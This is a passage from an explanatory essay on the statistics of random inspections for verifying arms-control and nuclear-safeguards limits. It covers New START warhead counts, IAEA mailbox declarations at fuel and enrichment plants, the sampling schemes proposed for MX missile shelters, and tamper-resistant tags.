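| Inspectors open random silos and count warheads | 2,000 | about $20 million |
| Inspectors read door sensors at random silos | 2,000 | about $4.5 million |
| Aircraft photograph random silos | 9,000 | about $3 million |
| Satellites photograph random silos | 9,000 | about $46 million |
| Teams pass every silo at least once every 12 hours | continuous | $44.9 million |
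| Door sensors report by satellite link | continuous | $3.6 million |

The cheapest random methods and the cheapest continuous one cost about the same, so price is not a reason to choose one over the other. Edenburn and Trost thought that sensors that report automatically might be best, but also called them the most uncertain option because their calculations left out false alarms, breakdowns and tampering. Their figures for random visits are also optimistic, because they assumed that inspectors would arrive with too little warning for Russia to hide the evidence. They acknowledged that this would be a significant departure from START's procedures.

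The comparison shows that a quota of ten inspections gives a fair chance of exposing an excess that stays in place for years but is weak against a sprint lasting less than three weeks. A strong check against such a sprint would require 200 times as many visits.

### Whether 18 visits a year were enough

Suppose Russia had 500 deployed missiles and had secretly put extra warheads on 50 of them. Ten random counts in a year would have had about a 65% chance of finding one. The chance would have been about 40% with 25 overloaded missiles and 10% with five. It would have reached 90% only if about a fifth of the missiles had carried extra warheads. These are best-case figures, calculated as if all ten Type One inspections went to missile or submarine bases and every missile was equally likely to be chosen. In practice, inspectors chose a base first and then a missile, so Russia could have kept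 all the overloaded missiles at one base that inspectors might not visit.

No defender of the treaty claimed that 18 visits could verify the total. Woolf writes that ten inspections a year "will not provide that kind of information." In her account, the inspections served to confirm what each side already knew from satellites, radar, electronic surveillance and the exchanged data. They were also meant to deter cheating. A government that overloaded 25 missiles would have run a 40% risk of exposure each year, or about 78% over three years, to gain perhaps a few dozen extra warheads.

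Events after 2020 provide a rough test of how much the inspections contributed. Inspections did not resume after the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* reports that a State Department spokesman denied this. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty, and by March it had stopped sending notifications. In response, the United States withheld its own data and notifications and refused to host Russian inspectors. American analysts thus lost the notifications three years after they lost the inspections, and then had to rely mainly on their own intelligence.

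In January 2023, when inspections had stopped but notifications continued, the State Department said that Russia was probably below 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. But the department could no longer verify the number precisely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two years later, after notifications had also stopped, it still had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

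So the confidence that there was no large violation continued without any visits, and must have rested mostly on satellites and other intelligence. Without visits, analysts lost precision about warheads, which sit out of sight under a missile's nose cone. It is hard to separate the contributions of the different sources further, because the notifications told analysts where to look, and the U.S. State Department (2023) described most of them as a means of verification that worked especially well with inspections. The later judgments also drew on the detailed picture of the Russian force that analysts had built from nine years of inspections and 12 of notifications.

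That description has been going out of date since 2023. New START expired in February 2026, at the end of a five-year extension, which ended each side's right to inspect the other's missiles.

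## Checking material that moves through a plant

A factory that makes reactor fuel has customers waiting, so it cannot easily stop all movement for a day of inspection, as a missile base can. Most of what it handles in a year is also never in the building at one time. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues report in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (1994) that about 1,000 fuel assemblies, the bundles of uranium rods that go into a reactor, passed through a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina in six months of 1993. About 160 of them were there on an average inspection day. If about 2,000 assemblies passed through in a year, a single yearly count would cover about 8% of them.

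For the other 92%, inspectors would have only the books of the *operator*, the company that runs the plant, and books can balance while material goes missing. Suppose the warehouse from the earlier examples becomes a depot that starts the year with 140 crated machines, receives 7,280, ships 7,280 and ends with 140. If the owner empties 364 of the crates and ships them empty to a customer who keeps quiet, an inspector who counts at the end of the year will still find 140 full crates, matching the books.

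Checking all the material that moves through a plant takes a lot of inspectors. In Canada, verifying the flow of fresh uranium between the fuel plants and the reactors would have taken 250 to 1,000 inspector-days a year, according to Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*.

### The mailbox

Gordon and Sanborn, of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, worked out a way to sample a flow in *Approach to IAEA material-balance verification with intermittent inspection* (1984). They were writing about a planned enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, that would ship all its output to American facilities where the IAEA could not inspect. Inspectors therefore had to check the material before it left. The method works like this:

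1. The operator and the inspectors agree on a *holding time*, also called a residence time, for each type of item.
2. Every day, the operator files a record of what has arrived, what the plant has finished and what has left, with an identity number and the amount of nuclear material for each item. The record goes into a "mailbox", such as a sealed computer. The operator can add a correction later but can't change or delete the original entry.
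3. The operator keeps each item available for the holding time before using or shipping it.
4. The inspectors choose their dates at random and don't tell the plant.
5. When they arrive, they open the mailbox and work out which items should still be within their holding time. These items are the sampling frame.
6. They draw a random sample from the frame, find the items, measure them and compare the results with the filed entries.

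Fishbone and colleagues give three conditions for drawing a conclusion about the whole flow from such a sample. Every item must have a chance of being selected, which is what the holding time is for. As in the warehouse, the operator must also commit to a declaration before the draw, which is what the mailbox is for, and must not be able to alter an item between its selection and measurement.

### From a few days to a whole year

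Suppose the depot takes in 20 crates a day and holds each for seven days. The inspector lists 52 possible dates, seven days apart, so that every crate is in the building on exactly one of them. She then draws 12 of these at random. Each crate has a 12 in 52 chance, or 23%, of being there when she comes.

This share is the number of visits multiplied by the holding time and divided by the length of the year. The table lists it for other combinations of visits and holding time.

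| Holding time | 6 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 24 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 7% | 13% | 26% |
| 7 days | 12% | 23% | 46% |
| 14 days | 23% | 46% | 92% |
| 28 days | 46% | 92% | 100% |

Doubling the holding time makes as much of the flow available for checking as doubling the number of visits. A longer holding time takes up the operator's storage space and delays deliveries, while more visits require more of the inspectors' time and more travel.

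Having access to only 23% of the crates barely reduces the inspector's chance of finding an empty one if the empty crates are spread evenly over the year. Suppose the owner empties 5% of the crates in this way, so that about seven of the 140 in the building are empty at any time. If the inspector opens ten crates on each visit, she has a 41% chance of finding an empty one that day and a 99.8% chance over the 12 visits. Her chance would be about the same if she opened 120 crates picked at random from all 7,280.

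The inspector can extend her result to the 40 weeks she missed because the owner didn't know in advance which weeks she would check. He filed the entries for all 52 weeks under the same risk of inspection, so the 12 weeks she saw are a fair sample of the rest. If he had known her dates, he could have kept every crate full in those 12 weeks and emptied crates only in the other 40, and she would have found nothing wrong however many she opened.

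As with the missile silos, her odds are much worse if he does all his cheating in a short period. If he empties every crate that arrives in a single week, she will catch him only if she has drawn a date in that week, a 23% chance. Her chance rises to 66% if he does it in four weeks of the year and 98% if he does it in 13. Opening more crates on each visit would make no difference, because every crate is empty in the weeks when he cheats and one is enough to show it.

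### The test at Westinghouse

The IAEA first tried random visits to a fuel plant at a General Electric site in the United States in 1989 and 1990, with two hours' notice. According to Sanborn and Lu, the agency did not reach its goal of verifying the entire flow, apparently in part because it had no mailbox there. The 1993 test at Westinghouse included a mailbox.

The plant received natural and low-enriched uranium as uranium hexafluoride, a compound shipped in steel cylinders, and turned it into fuel assemblies. The test covered two strata, the cylinders coming in and the assemblies going out, and by agreement left out everything in between.

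The mailbox was a desktop computer in a sealed aluminum box, with its keyboard locked inside. Westinghouse staff could reach only a floppy disk drive. Each working day they switched the computer on and inserted a disk listing the "births", "changes", "deaths" and "shipments" of items, and they also faxed the data to Vienna. For a cylinder, "birth" meant arrival and "death" meant connection to the process. For an assembly, "birth" meant completion and "death" meant packing.

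*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995) describes eight unannounced visits by IAEA inspectors between March and August. The inspectors usually came directly from Canada, where the agency has a regional office. They broke the seal on the mailbox, copied the new entries and ran a program that listed the items still within their holding time. They also asked for the plant's inventory list, which took staff about 75 minutes to produce. Then they counted and identified the items, and put temporary seals on those selected for measurement to prevent tampering. Most of the measurements took place after the first day.

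On an average visit, the building held about 160 assemblies, of which about 24 were still within the planned holding time. The inspectors checked about three of these 24 for gamma rays, which show whether uranium is present. They measured about two with a neutron collar, an instrument that fits around an assembly and gives a better estimate of how much uranium it holds. At that rate, they measured at most about 40 assemblies in six months. A random sample of 40 would have had about an 87% chance of including a fake if 5% of the 1,000 assemblies had been fakes throughout the period, and about a one-in-three chance if 1% had been.

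These odds are only a guide, because the assemblies didn't all have the same chance of selection. The planned holding time was seven days until June and four days after that, but workers often had to pack assemblies sooner. They packed about 20% within four days and about 40% within seven. Sanborn and Lu say that only a small percentage escaped verification for this reason. Both can be true because an assembly that left on day three could still have been selected on the first two days, though it was less likely to be.

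The filing went better, with about 80% of the entries for assemblies arriving the day after the event. Another 15% arrived three days after it because nobody filed at weekends. Only about ten assemblies, or 1%, had their birth and death declared on the same day.

Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the mailbox and the surprise visits were both practical at a large plant. The test showed that inspectors could carry out the procedures, but it didn't test whether they would catch a diversion. It also put a burden on the operator, Westinghouse, which had to file every day for six months, provide lists and escorts without warning, and host each inspection for two or three days. The inspectors had to sort out discrepancies between the mailbox, the plant's list and what was on the floor. Some were data errors, but others arose because the plant kept working while the inspectors counted.

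### Surprise visits to centrifuge plants

Enrichment plants pose a further problem, because an operator could secretly make something other than the declared product. In a gas centrifuge plant, rows of fast-spinning machines separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. The machines are linked in *cascades*, and an operator can rearrange a cascade that makes reactor fuel to make highly enriched uranium for weapons.

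Between 1980 and 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology met with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on how to inspect centrifuge plants. For the cascade halls, they chose *limited-frequency unannounced access*, which requires the operator to let inspectors in within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during a scheduled inspection or on a random day without warning. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, a measure of enrichment capacity, they expected 4 to 12 such visits annually. The number would depend on how quickly the operator could convert the cascades to make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

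The project did not deal with an operator who secretly feeds in extra uranium to make extra low-enriched uranium, which a hidden plant could then enrich further. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, wrote that the IAEA was visiting centrifuge plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year but had no way to detect this. They proposed that the operator report to a mailbox, almost as it happens, each time a cylinder is connected or disconnected. Inspectors would come on random days and compare the cylinders attached to the plant with the entries. Because the operator might disconnect an undeclared cylinder while the inspectors were on their way, video cameras would watch the connection points from the moment the inspection was announced, or all year round.

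In one example, an operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part to make extra fuel. Producing 75 kg of uranium-235 this way takes 19 days, and the operator can do it on 351 days of the year. A random visit has a 19 in 351 chance of falling while the undeclared cylinders are attached, so 13 visits give about a 51% chance that at least one does. The IAEA's goal for low-enriched uranium was 50%. An operator who could divert 40% of the capacity would finish in ten days, and by the same formula inspectors would need about 24 visits to reach 50%.

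Inspectors would also check the declared cylinders during the same visits. Boyer and colleagues worked out four combinations of visits and holding times that would each give about a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity. The last column gives the approximate chance that a particular cylinder is present during an inspection. Like their formula, it adds the length of the visit to the holding time.

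| Random visits a year | Holding time | Length of each visit | Chance that a cylinder is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 61% |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 63% |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 65% |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 64% |

The chance hardly varies because the authors chose each holding time to make up for the number of visits. They thought operators would not accept the first combination and the IAEA would not want to make as many trips as the last required, so they favored 10 to 14 visits. Only the upper end of that range is enough to detect the secret production in their other example. Operators would also hold cylinders for less time than under the existing monthly inspections, when they held them for about 30 days.

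Relying on visits is harder to justify at larger plants. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser consider a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year. If the operator reconfigured one-eighth of the plant, it could produce 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium in a month. Even with 12 random visits a year, the chance that none falls in a given month is about 35%. They recommend unattended instruments that prompt the IAEA to send inspectors, much as door sensors could have prompted inspections at missile silos.

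### How the inference breaks down

If the operator can file declarations late, he can wait to see whether inspectors come and then write whatever suits him. At Westinghouse, an inspector arriving on a Sunday could have found Friday's assemblies still undeclared. The operator has the same opportunity if he can edit entries without leaving a trace.

In a later experiment at Portsmouth, the IAEA tried to remove the delay. An older enrichment plant there was diluting highly enriched uranium from the American weapons program. *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending* (Aronson and Gordon, 2000) describes how staff entered each cylinder's connection and disconnection around the clock from December 1997 to July 1998. The holding times ranged from 18 hours for a nearly empty cylinder to 186 hours for a large full one.

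Faster filing led to many errors because shift supervisors, rather than the plant's accountants, were entering the data. Inspectors and staff used the plant's logs to resolve all but one of the discrepancies. After five random inspections, the IAEA concluded with high confidence that the plant had diluted 3.7 tonnes. That confidence also came from sealed scales that had weighed the cylinders continuously and cameras that had monitored them.

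The dates also have to stay secret. A hotel booking or a visa application could reveal an inspection in advance, and an operator who knows that the inspectors have used up their visits for the year need not worry about another inspection until January.

Inspectors also need time to get through the gate. Access took up to two hours at General Electric and no more than 30 minutes at ABB Atom's Swedish fuel plant, which hosted a trial in 1995 and 1996. At Portsmouth, planners expected it to take about one hour during working hours and up to three hours at other times. An hour's delay doesn't matter if the operator would need a day to replace a fake assembly, but it may be long enough to disconnect a cylinder.

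### Objections and present use

Lu and Teichmann, in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, argue that random inspections intrude less on a plant's work and use inspectors' time more efficiently. The ABB Atom trial partly supports this. The operator filed a week in advance and kept nearly all the material available, which avoided the trouble with holding times. Sanborn and Lu write that the operator favored the method and that, according to the report on the trial, it was cost-effective. But according to the same report, the IAEA lacked the resources for an adequate chance of detecting defects.

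The IAEA became interested in random inspections largely because the number of plants was growing and its inspection budget was not. Advisers who met in 1991 accepted the statistics but worried about keeping the plans confidential and about inspectors' morale. They also asked what the agency should report about a plant that had not been selected for inspection.

In some countries, inspectors can deal with flows with less work by treating several plants as one zone. They count everything in all the plants at about the same time, so they needn't check what moves between them. In the Canadian trial, this took only eight extra inspector-days a year. This method can't replace the mailbox at a plant like the one planned for Portsmouth, because inspectors had no access to that plant's customers.

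The IAEA's criteria for 1991 to 1995 endorsed random inspections for checking flows at fuel plants. Later in the decade, the agency concluded that, in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, it already had the legal authority to make unannounced inspections at certain points in declared facilities. The additional protocol also lets inspectors who are visiting a site see any place on it at two hours' notice. The agency has since introduced a standard approach for centrifuge plants, which includes random inspections and mailbox declarations, and tested it at a plant in Gronau, Germany. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the agency now chooses inspection dates at random, because its total of field verifications for 2025 does not separate random visits from scheduled ones.

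## Checking places declared empty

At the fuel plants, inspectors mostly checked that declared material was still there. To verify a limit on how much someone may own, they need to check instead that places declared empty are empty. Suppose the warehouse owner has promised to own no more than 1,000 machines. His warehouse has 5,000 numbered shelves, each with room for one machine, and he declares that 1,000 are full and 4,000 are empty.

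Since a sample of the full shelves can't reveal a surplus, the inspector samples the ones declared empty. If 200 extra machines are hidden there, they take up 5% of the 4,000 shelves, so 45 checks again have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

A clean result also puts an upper limit on the total. By the rule of three, 300 clean checks mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the 4,000 "empty" shelves hold a machine. That is fewer than 40 extra machines, so the owner has fewer than 1,040 in total, provided that he can only keep them on numbered shelves. The limit rises with the number of empty shelves. If there were 40,000, the same 300 checks would
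 only show that there were fewer than 400 extra machines.

New START made limited use of this idea by letting inspectors at a missile base pick one launcher that the host had declared empty and check it. Pentagon analysts had worked out the idea much more fully in 1980, for a missile system in which about 95% of the places were meant to be empty.

### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

The MX was an American long-range missile that carried ten warheads. Its planners feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy missiles in fixed silos, so in 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide the MX. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, describes the plan. The Air Force would build 200 clusters of 23 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah, with the shelters about a mile apart. Each cluster would hold one missile and 22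 decoys, which a truck would shuffle among the shelters. To be sure of hitting all 200 missiles, the Soviet Union would have to attack all 4,600 shelters.

The MX plan worked only if the Soviet Union didn't know where the missiles were, but an arms treaty required it to know how many there were. SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979 but never ratified, limited missile launchers, and each side was to check the other's with satellites and similar means. Satellites could count silos, but a count of MX shelters would have been 4,600 whether the United States had 200 missiles or 2,000. The Soviet Union argued that the shelters were themselves new fixed launchers, which the treaty banned. American officials replied that a shelter couldn't launch anything without the separate equipment that traveled with the missile.

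Opening every shelter at once would have revealed where every missile was, as well as how many there were. The United States had apparently already looked for a way around this problem for its older Minuteman missiles. Simmons (1998) writes in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States considered a system of signed electronic messages that would let the Soviet Union verify how many of 1,000 silos held missiles without learning which ones. The system required signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

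Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so even a short hidden message could have broken the secrecy. The background to his story is less certain. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a reader objected that SALT II required no cut in Minuteman missiles and suggested that Simmons might have been thinking of the MX.

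### Drawing from covered balls

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization working for the Pentagon, took up the sampling question in March 1980. In *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes*, Berinati and Henry (1980) compared three proposals using one simplified model with 4,000 shelters and 200 legal missiles. The *deployer*, who owns the missiles, may have hidden another 20 to 200 in the remaining shelters, and inspectors may open 20 to 100 shelters. Berinati and Henry assumed that the deployer couldn't interfere with the random draw.

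One proposal, TRW Method II, came from the engineering company TRW, which was helping the Air Force to manage the MX program. It uses numbered balls and a neutral party:

1. The deployer, the inspector and the neutral party check a set of 4,000 balls, one for each shelter.
2. The neutral party draws the balls one at a time and puts each inside a cover with a different number, then wraps it.
3. A sensor belonging to the deployer secretly records which ball is in which cover.
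4. After mixing the balls, the neutral party draws them again and removes the wrapping, so that everyone can see the cover numbers but not the shelter numbers.
5. The deployer takes out the 200 balls for the shelters with legal missiles and destroys them at once. By doing so, it declares that the other 3,800 shelters are empty.
6. A random draw picks some of the 3,800 balls. Only these lose their covers, and the inspectors visit those shelters.
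7. The parties destroy the rest of the balls without opening them.

If the deployer had handed over a list of 3,800 empty shelters, the inspector could have located the missiles from the shelters left off it. With the covers, the deployer commits to the same declaration without revealing it. Because the deployer may remove only 200 balls, the balls for any extra missiles have to stay in the draw. Berinati and Henry knew of no way for the deployer to improve its odds.

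If the deployer is honest, the inspectors learn the locations of a few empty shelters but not of any missiles. The danger comes from the deployer's own records, because its representative needs a list of every missile's location.

The chance of catching a violation follows from the general formula for draws without replacement. Let M be the number of illegal missiles and N the number of shelters inspected, and let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Inspectors could draw C(3800, N) different samples from the shelters declared empty, all equally likely. In C(3800 − M, N) of them, every shelter really is empty. The detection probability is therefore

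1 − C(3800 − M, N) / C(3800, N)

The table gives the results for a single round of inspections.

| Illegal missiles | 20 shelters inspected | 40 inspected | 60 inspected | 100 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 19% | 27% | 41% |
| 40 | 19% | 35% | 47% | 66% |
| 100 | 41% | 66% | 80% | 93% |
| 200 | 66% | 89% | 96% | 99.6% |

These figures agree with the study by Berinati and Henry. For 120 illegal missiles and 20 inspections, the formula gives a probability of 0.4745, and they report 0.4746 for a scheme they show is mathematically identical at that sample size.

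### Declaring missiles by the set

Under that scheme, called Schultis 2 after its author, W. J. Schultis of the same institute, the deployer gives a count instead of a list. A neutral party puts 4,000 balls marked with shelter numbers in a basket and draws them out in 200 random sets of 20. The deployer sees which shelters are in each set and declares how many missiles the set contains. The inspector then sorts the sets by declared number, picks one to five, and opens all 20 shelters in each.

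If there are 200 missiles, chance alone should leave about 71 of the 200 sets empty. If there are 320, only about 37 will be empty. The deployer can't admit this, because its declarations have to add up to 200 missiles. The next table shows the problem this creates for it.

| Number of sets with | no missiles | 1 missile | 2 missiles | 3 missiles | 4 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if there are 200 missiles | 71 | 76 | 38 | 12 | 3 |
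| Expected if there are 320 missiles | 37 | 67 | 54 | 28 | 10 |
| Declaration that best hides the extra 120 | 52 | 96 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the deployer declares what an honest one would be expected to declare. It has to call 71 sets empty when only 37 are, so 34 of the declarations are false. An inspector who opens one of the 71 sets has a 48% chance of catching the lie. She has no reason to open a set declared to hold two or more missiles, because the deployer has plenty of those and can always point to genuine ones.

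The deployer can lower its chance of being caught by declaring fewer empty sets and more sets with a single missile. In the last row of the table, it declares 52 empty sets and 96 with one missile. Opening a set from either group then exposes a lie only about 30% of the time, so the inspector's chance of detection falls by more than a third.

This lie would look suspicious, because the neutral party dealt out the sets at random and an honest deployer would rarely end up with so few empty ones. To hide 40 missiles, the deployer would have to declare 63 empty sets, and Berinati and Henry put the chance of that happening honestly at 4%. To hide 60, it would have to declare 59, with a chance of 0.4%. They concluded that the lie was plausible only for about 20 illegal missiles or fewer. Even that limit may be too high, because they tested only the number of empty sets. In the example with 120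 extra missiles, the lie also leaves no sets with three or four missiles, when chance should produce about 15.

The lie could still help hide a small violation. By the study's formula, inspecting five sets gives a 41% chance of finding 20 illegal missiles if the deployer declares the expected numbers, but only about 20% if it uses its best lie.

Berinati and Henry calculated that 100 inspections under this scheme would disclose the positions of about five legal missiles on average, if the inspector picked sets without regard to what the deployer declared. An inspector who opened only sets declared empty would see no missiles unless the deployer was cheating. Schultis also suggested a way to protect the missiles in sets not declared empty. Once the inspector had chosen a set, the deployer would send one transporter for each missile it had declared there and take those missiles away, so all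 20 shelters should then be empty.

The deployer would also need a system that could report how many missiles were in any set of 20 shelters. Anyone with access to it could locate every missile by asking about enough different sets. The authors thought engineers might be able to design a system that prevented this.

### Searching around a missile

The remaining proposal, Cooper's sample and search, doesn't require the deployer to disclose where missiles are. It treats the force as 200 fixed groups of 20 neighboring shelters, with one legal missile per group, much like the clusters the Air Force planned. The inspector opens one shelter in each of several groups. If it is empty, she moves on to the next group. If she finds a missile, she may open more shelters in the same group, and a second missile proves a violation.

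Because the groups are fixed, the deployer can choose how to arrange its extra missiles among them. Berinati and Henry assumed that the deployer knew the inspection plan and chose the best arrangement. If inspectors open only about 20 shelters in total, the deployer should pack 10 to 16 extra missiles into each of a few groups and hope that the inspectors sample other groups. With 100 inspections, inspectors would probably sample a packed group, so the deployer does better to put one extra missile in each of many groups. An inspector who samples a group with two missiles has only a one-in-ten chance of opening a shelter with a missile, and she must then find the other one.

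Inspectors must also choose how many shelters to search in each group, since searching all of them uses up visits that they could spend on other groups. Of the options that Berinati and Henry tried, opening 11 of the other 19 shelters worked best. By their formulas, 100 inspections on this plan have about a 30% chance of finding 20 illegal missiles and a 94% chance of finding 200.

They also considered sampling all 200 groups and fully searching any group where a missile turned up. Against 20 illegal missiles, this would mean opening about 409 shelters for a 76% chance of success. Drawing the same number of shelters under TRW Method II would give about a 90% chance. Much of the advantage comes from the random mixing of the balls, because the deployer then gains nothing by choosing where to put the extra missiles.

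### What 100 inspections could establish

The table compares the schemes for 100 inspections. In each case, the number of positions disclosed is the study's estimate for an honest deployer.

| Scheme | Missile positions disclosed | Information the deployer must keep | Chance of finding 20 illegal missiles | Chance of finding 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRW Method II | 0 | a list of every missile's location | 41% | 99.6% |
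| Schultis 2 | 5 | a way to count the missiles in any set | 41%, or about 20% against the best lie | 99.6% |
| Cooper's sample and search | 3 | none | about 30% | about 94% |

Disclosing even three or five positions out of 200 could be risky, according to the study, although a truck could move the missiles afterwards. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a device for detecting missiles inside shelters, it could have used a confirmed position to test whether the device worked. A working detector would have endangered the whole force.

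Berinati and Henry did not name a best method. They thought one might prefer Cooper's method against 200 illegal missiles, because it needed no list and kept the inspectors within fewer groups, but that its lower chance of detection might be too great a drawback if there were only 20. They considered 100 inspections tolerable and were surprised by how well even 20 inspections worked against a large violation. But they wrote that at low levels of cheating the odds were "liable to be unacceptable" even with 100 inspections.

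That verdict seems right for a single round. Under TRW Method II, inspectors would have to open about 43 shelters for a 90% chance of finding at least one of 200 illegal missiles, and about 410 if there were only 20. Repeated rounds help if the illegal missiles stay where they are. Four rounds of 100 inspections, each using a new random sample of shelters, would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of 20. Those 20 missiles would have carried 200 warheads, and according to the paper, some people wanted inspections to catch violations of that size.

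The study's figures also assume that a missile stays put between the draw and the inspectors' arrival. An early MX design would have let a missile dash between shelters, so even a very short notice period would have been too long. The Air Force dropped that feature in April 1980.

### When the list of places is complete

All three schemes depend on the 4,000 shelters being the only places where a missile could be. The MX plans gave good physical reasons to believe this. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the Air Force planned to assemble the missiles in a separate area where satellites could watch, then send them to the clusters along strengthened roads. A missile weighed about 87 tonnes. The loaded vehicle that moved it between shelters would have weighed about 725 tonnes and could not have left the cluster's roads. Barriers would have sealed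 off each cluster, and removing a barrier would have left marks that satellites could see.

These measures would have made the list of shelters a nearly complete list of the places where a missile could be in the deployment area. They would also have let the Soviet Union count the missiles on their way in, reducing the need for sampling. As a further check, the Air Force planned that at least once a year crews would dig away five feet of earth and open two ports in every shelter's roof, making the inside visible to satellites. GAO thought that watching the assembly and delivery should be enough to prevent secret deployment, and that the ports seemed unnecessary.

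The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the two sides could verify a limit on such missiles if engineers designed the system for it from the start. It was more worried about the Soviet Union building shelters of its own. With thousands of spare shelters, and the roads and crews to serve them, a government could add missiles quickly, and these would be especially hard to detect once inside. Silos posed less of a problem because digging many new ones would be slow and conspicuous.

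These views were never tested, because President Reagan abandoned the shelter plan in October 1981. His administration had come into office that year with doubts about the shelters, and in March Defense Secretary Weinberger appointed the Townes Panel to review the alternatives, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos.

Missiles could also have been kept outside the shelters, so even a complete list of shelters would not have covered every possible location. GAO cites an estimate that the program would need 339 missiles for testing, deployment and spares, although only 200 were to go into shelters. Tests would have used up some of the other 139, and the rest would have been legally kept in storage. Inspectors who found a sample of shelters empty could have estimated a maximum for the number of missiles in shelters,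 but they would have had no evidence about the number in warehouses. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a country with empty shelters and a stockpile could suddenly renounce a treaty and deploy the extra missiles.

American critics of SALT had a similar complaint about Soviet silos. In December 1978 a panel of the House Armed Services Committee warned that the Soviet Union could reload the silos of two missile types with extra missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*. Witnesses had told the committee that reloading would take only hours. The warning did not establish how many spare missiles existed. But if the witnesses were right, even a perfect count of the missiles in silos could have badly understated how many the Soviet Union could fire.

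## Tags, fakes and imperfect checks

Under Cooper's scheme for the MX, an inspector who found one missile in a group of shelters had to find a second to prove a violation, because legal and illegal missiles looked alike. If each of the 200 legal missiles had carried a mark that the United States couldn't copy, a single unmarked missile would have been enough. A *tag* is a mark like this, attached to an item or built into it, that identifies the item as one of those allowed.

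### Turning a limit into a ban

A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit, because one sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation. Under a limit, a sighting is little evidence of a violation unless the inspector knows how many other weapons there are. Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin, in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), proposed making exactly as many tags as the treaty allowed weapons and attaching one to each. This would turn the limit into a ban on untagged weapons, so inspectors could detect a violation by finding one untagged weapon anywhere, without counting the total.

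Without tags, inspectors can't add counts from different visits to get a total. In one example, they find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The owner may have 120 missiles, or it may have 50 and move them between sites. To find out, inspectors would have to count at every site at the same time, which would take a great many people and would also show them where to aim to destroy the whole force.

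Tags also help reveal a surplus, which a sample of declared items can't do. With tags, the inspector can test any item she finds at a site, declared or not, and a surplus item becomes a defect she can recognize.

In *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, the physicist Richard Garwin (2001) compared tags to license plates. If cars had no plates, a government that wanted to count them would have to gather them all in a few fields, arrange them in blocks of ten and a hundred, and make sure there were none anywhere else. With plates, it can look for cars that don't have one.

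### Twenty thousand tanks

In *Tags* (1990), Fetter and Garwin applied the idea to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating. NATO's proposed limits totaled 147,200 tanks, guns, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters.

In their example, a country is allowed 20,000 tanks. It keeps 400 at each of 50 declared sites and paints a number on each tank. It then secretly adds 2,000 tanks, spreads them among the sites and gives them the same numbers as legal tanks at other sites. Every week inspectors visit two sites at random and read the numbers on 10% of the tanks. Since every tank has a number, they can prove a violation only by finding the same number at both sites. The chance of that is about 1.4% a week, or about 50% over a year.

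The odds are poor because inspectors have to find both tanks in a matching pair. The calculation compares only numbers read in the same week, presumably because a number seen at one site in March and at another in June could belong to a tank that had moved.

If the country can't copy the tags, its surplus tanks must go untagged, and finding one proves a violation. About one tank in 11 is then untagged, so the chance that 40 checks at a single site all find tagged tanks is (10/11)^40, or 2.2%. The inspectors have a 98% chance of proving the violation on their first site visit.

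By the same arithmetic, inspectors would need 25 checks across all 147,200 items in the proposed treaty for a 90% chance of exposing a 10% surplus, 232 checks for a 1% surplus, and about 3,350 for a surplus of only 100 items. These figures assume that surplus items are mixed in with the legal ones and that every item is equally likely to be drawn.

Cost was not much of an obstacle, because even at $15,000 each the tags would have come to roughly $2 billion, a small fraction of what the two alliances spent on their forces every year. The treaty they signed in November 1990 relied on declarations and inspectors instead of such tags.

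### What a tag has to withstand

The serial numbers that inspectors read on missiles under New START were tags of the simplest kind, and an owner who wants to cheat can attack a simple tag in several ways. Fetter and Garwin discuss four:

- Copying. An owner who can make more tags can cover its whole surplus. One defense is a pattern that nobody can reproduce, such as flakes of glitter suspended in epoxy, which reflect light differently from every angle. The pattern needn't be secret. They also suggest offering a prize to anyone who can defeat the tag before a treaty adopts it.
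- Relaying, which they call spoofing. If inspectors read tags from a distance, a fake tag could pass their signal to a genuine tag somewhere else and return its answer.
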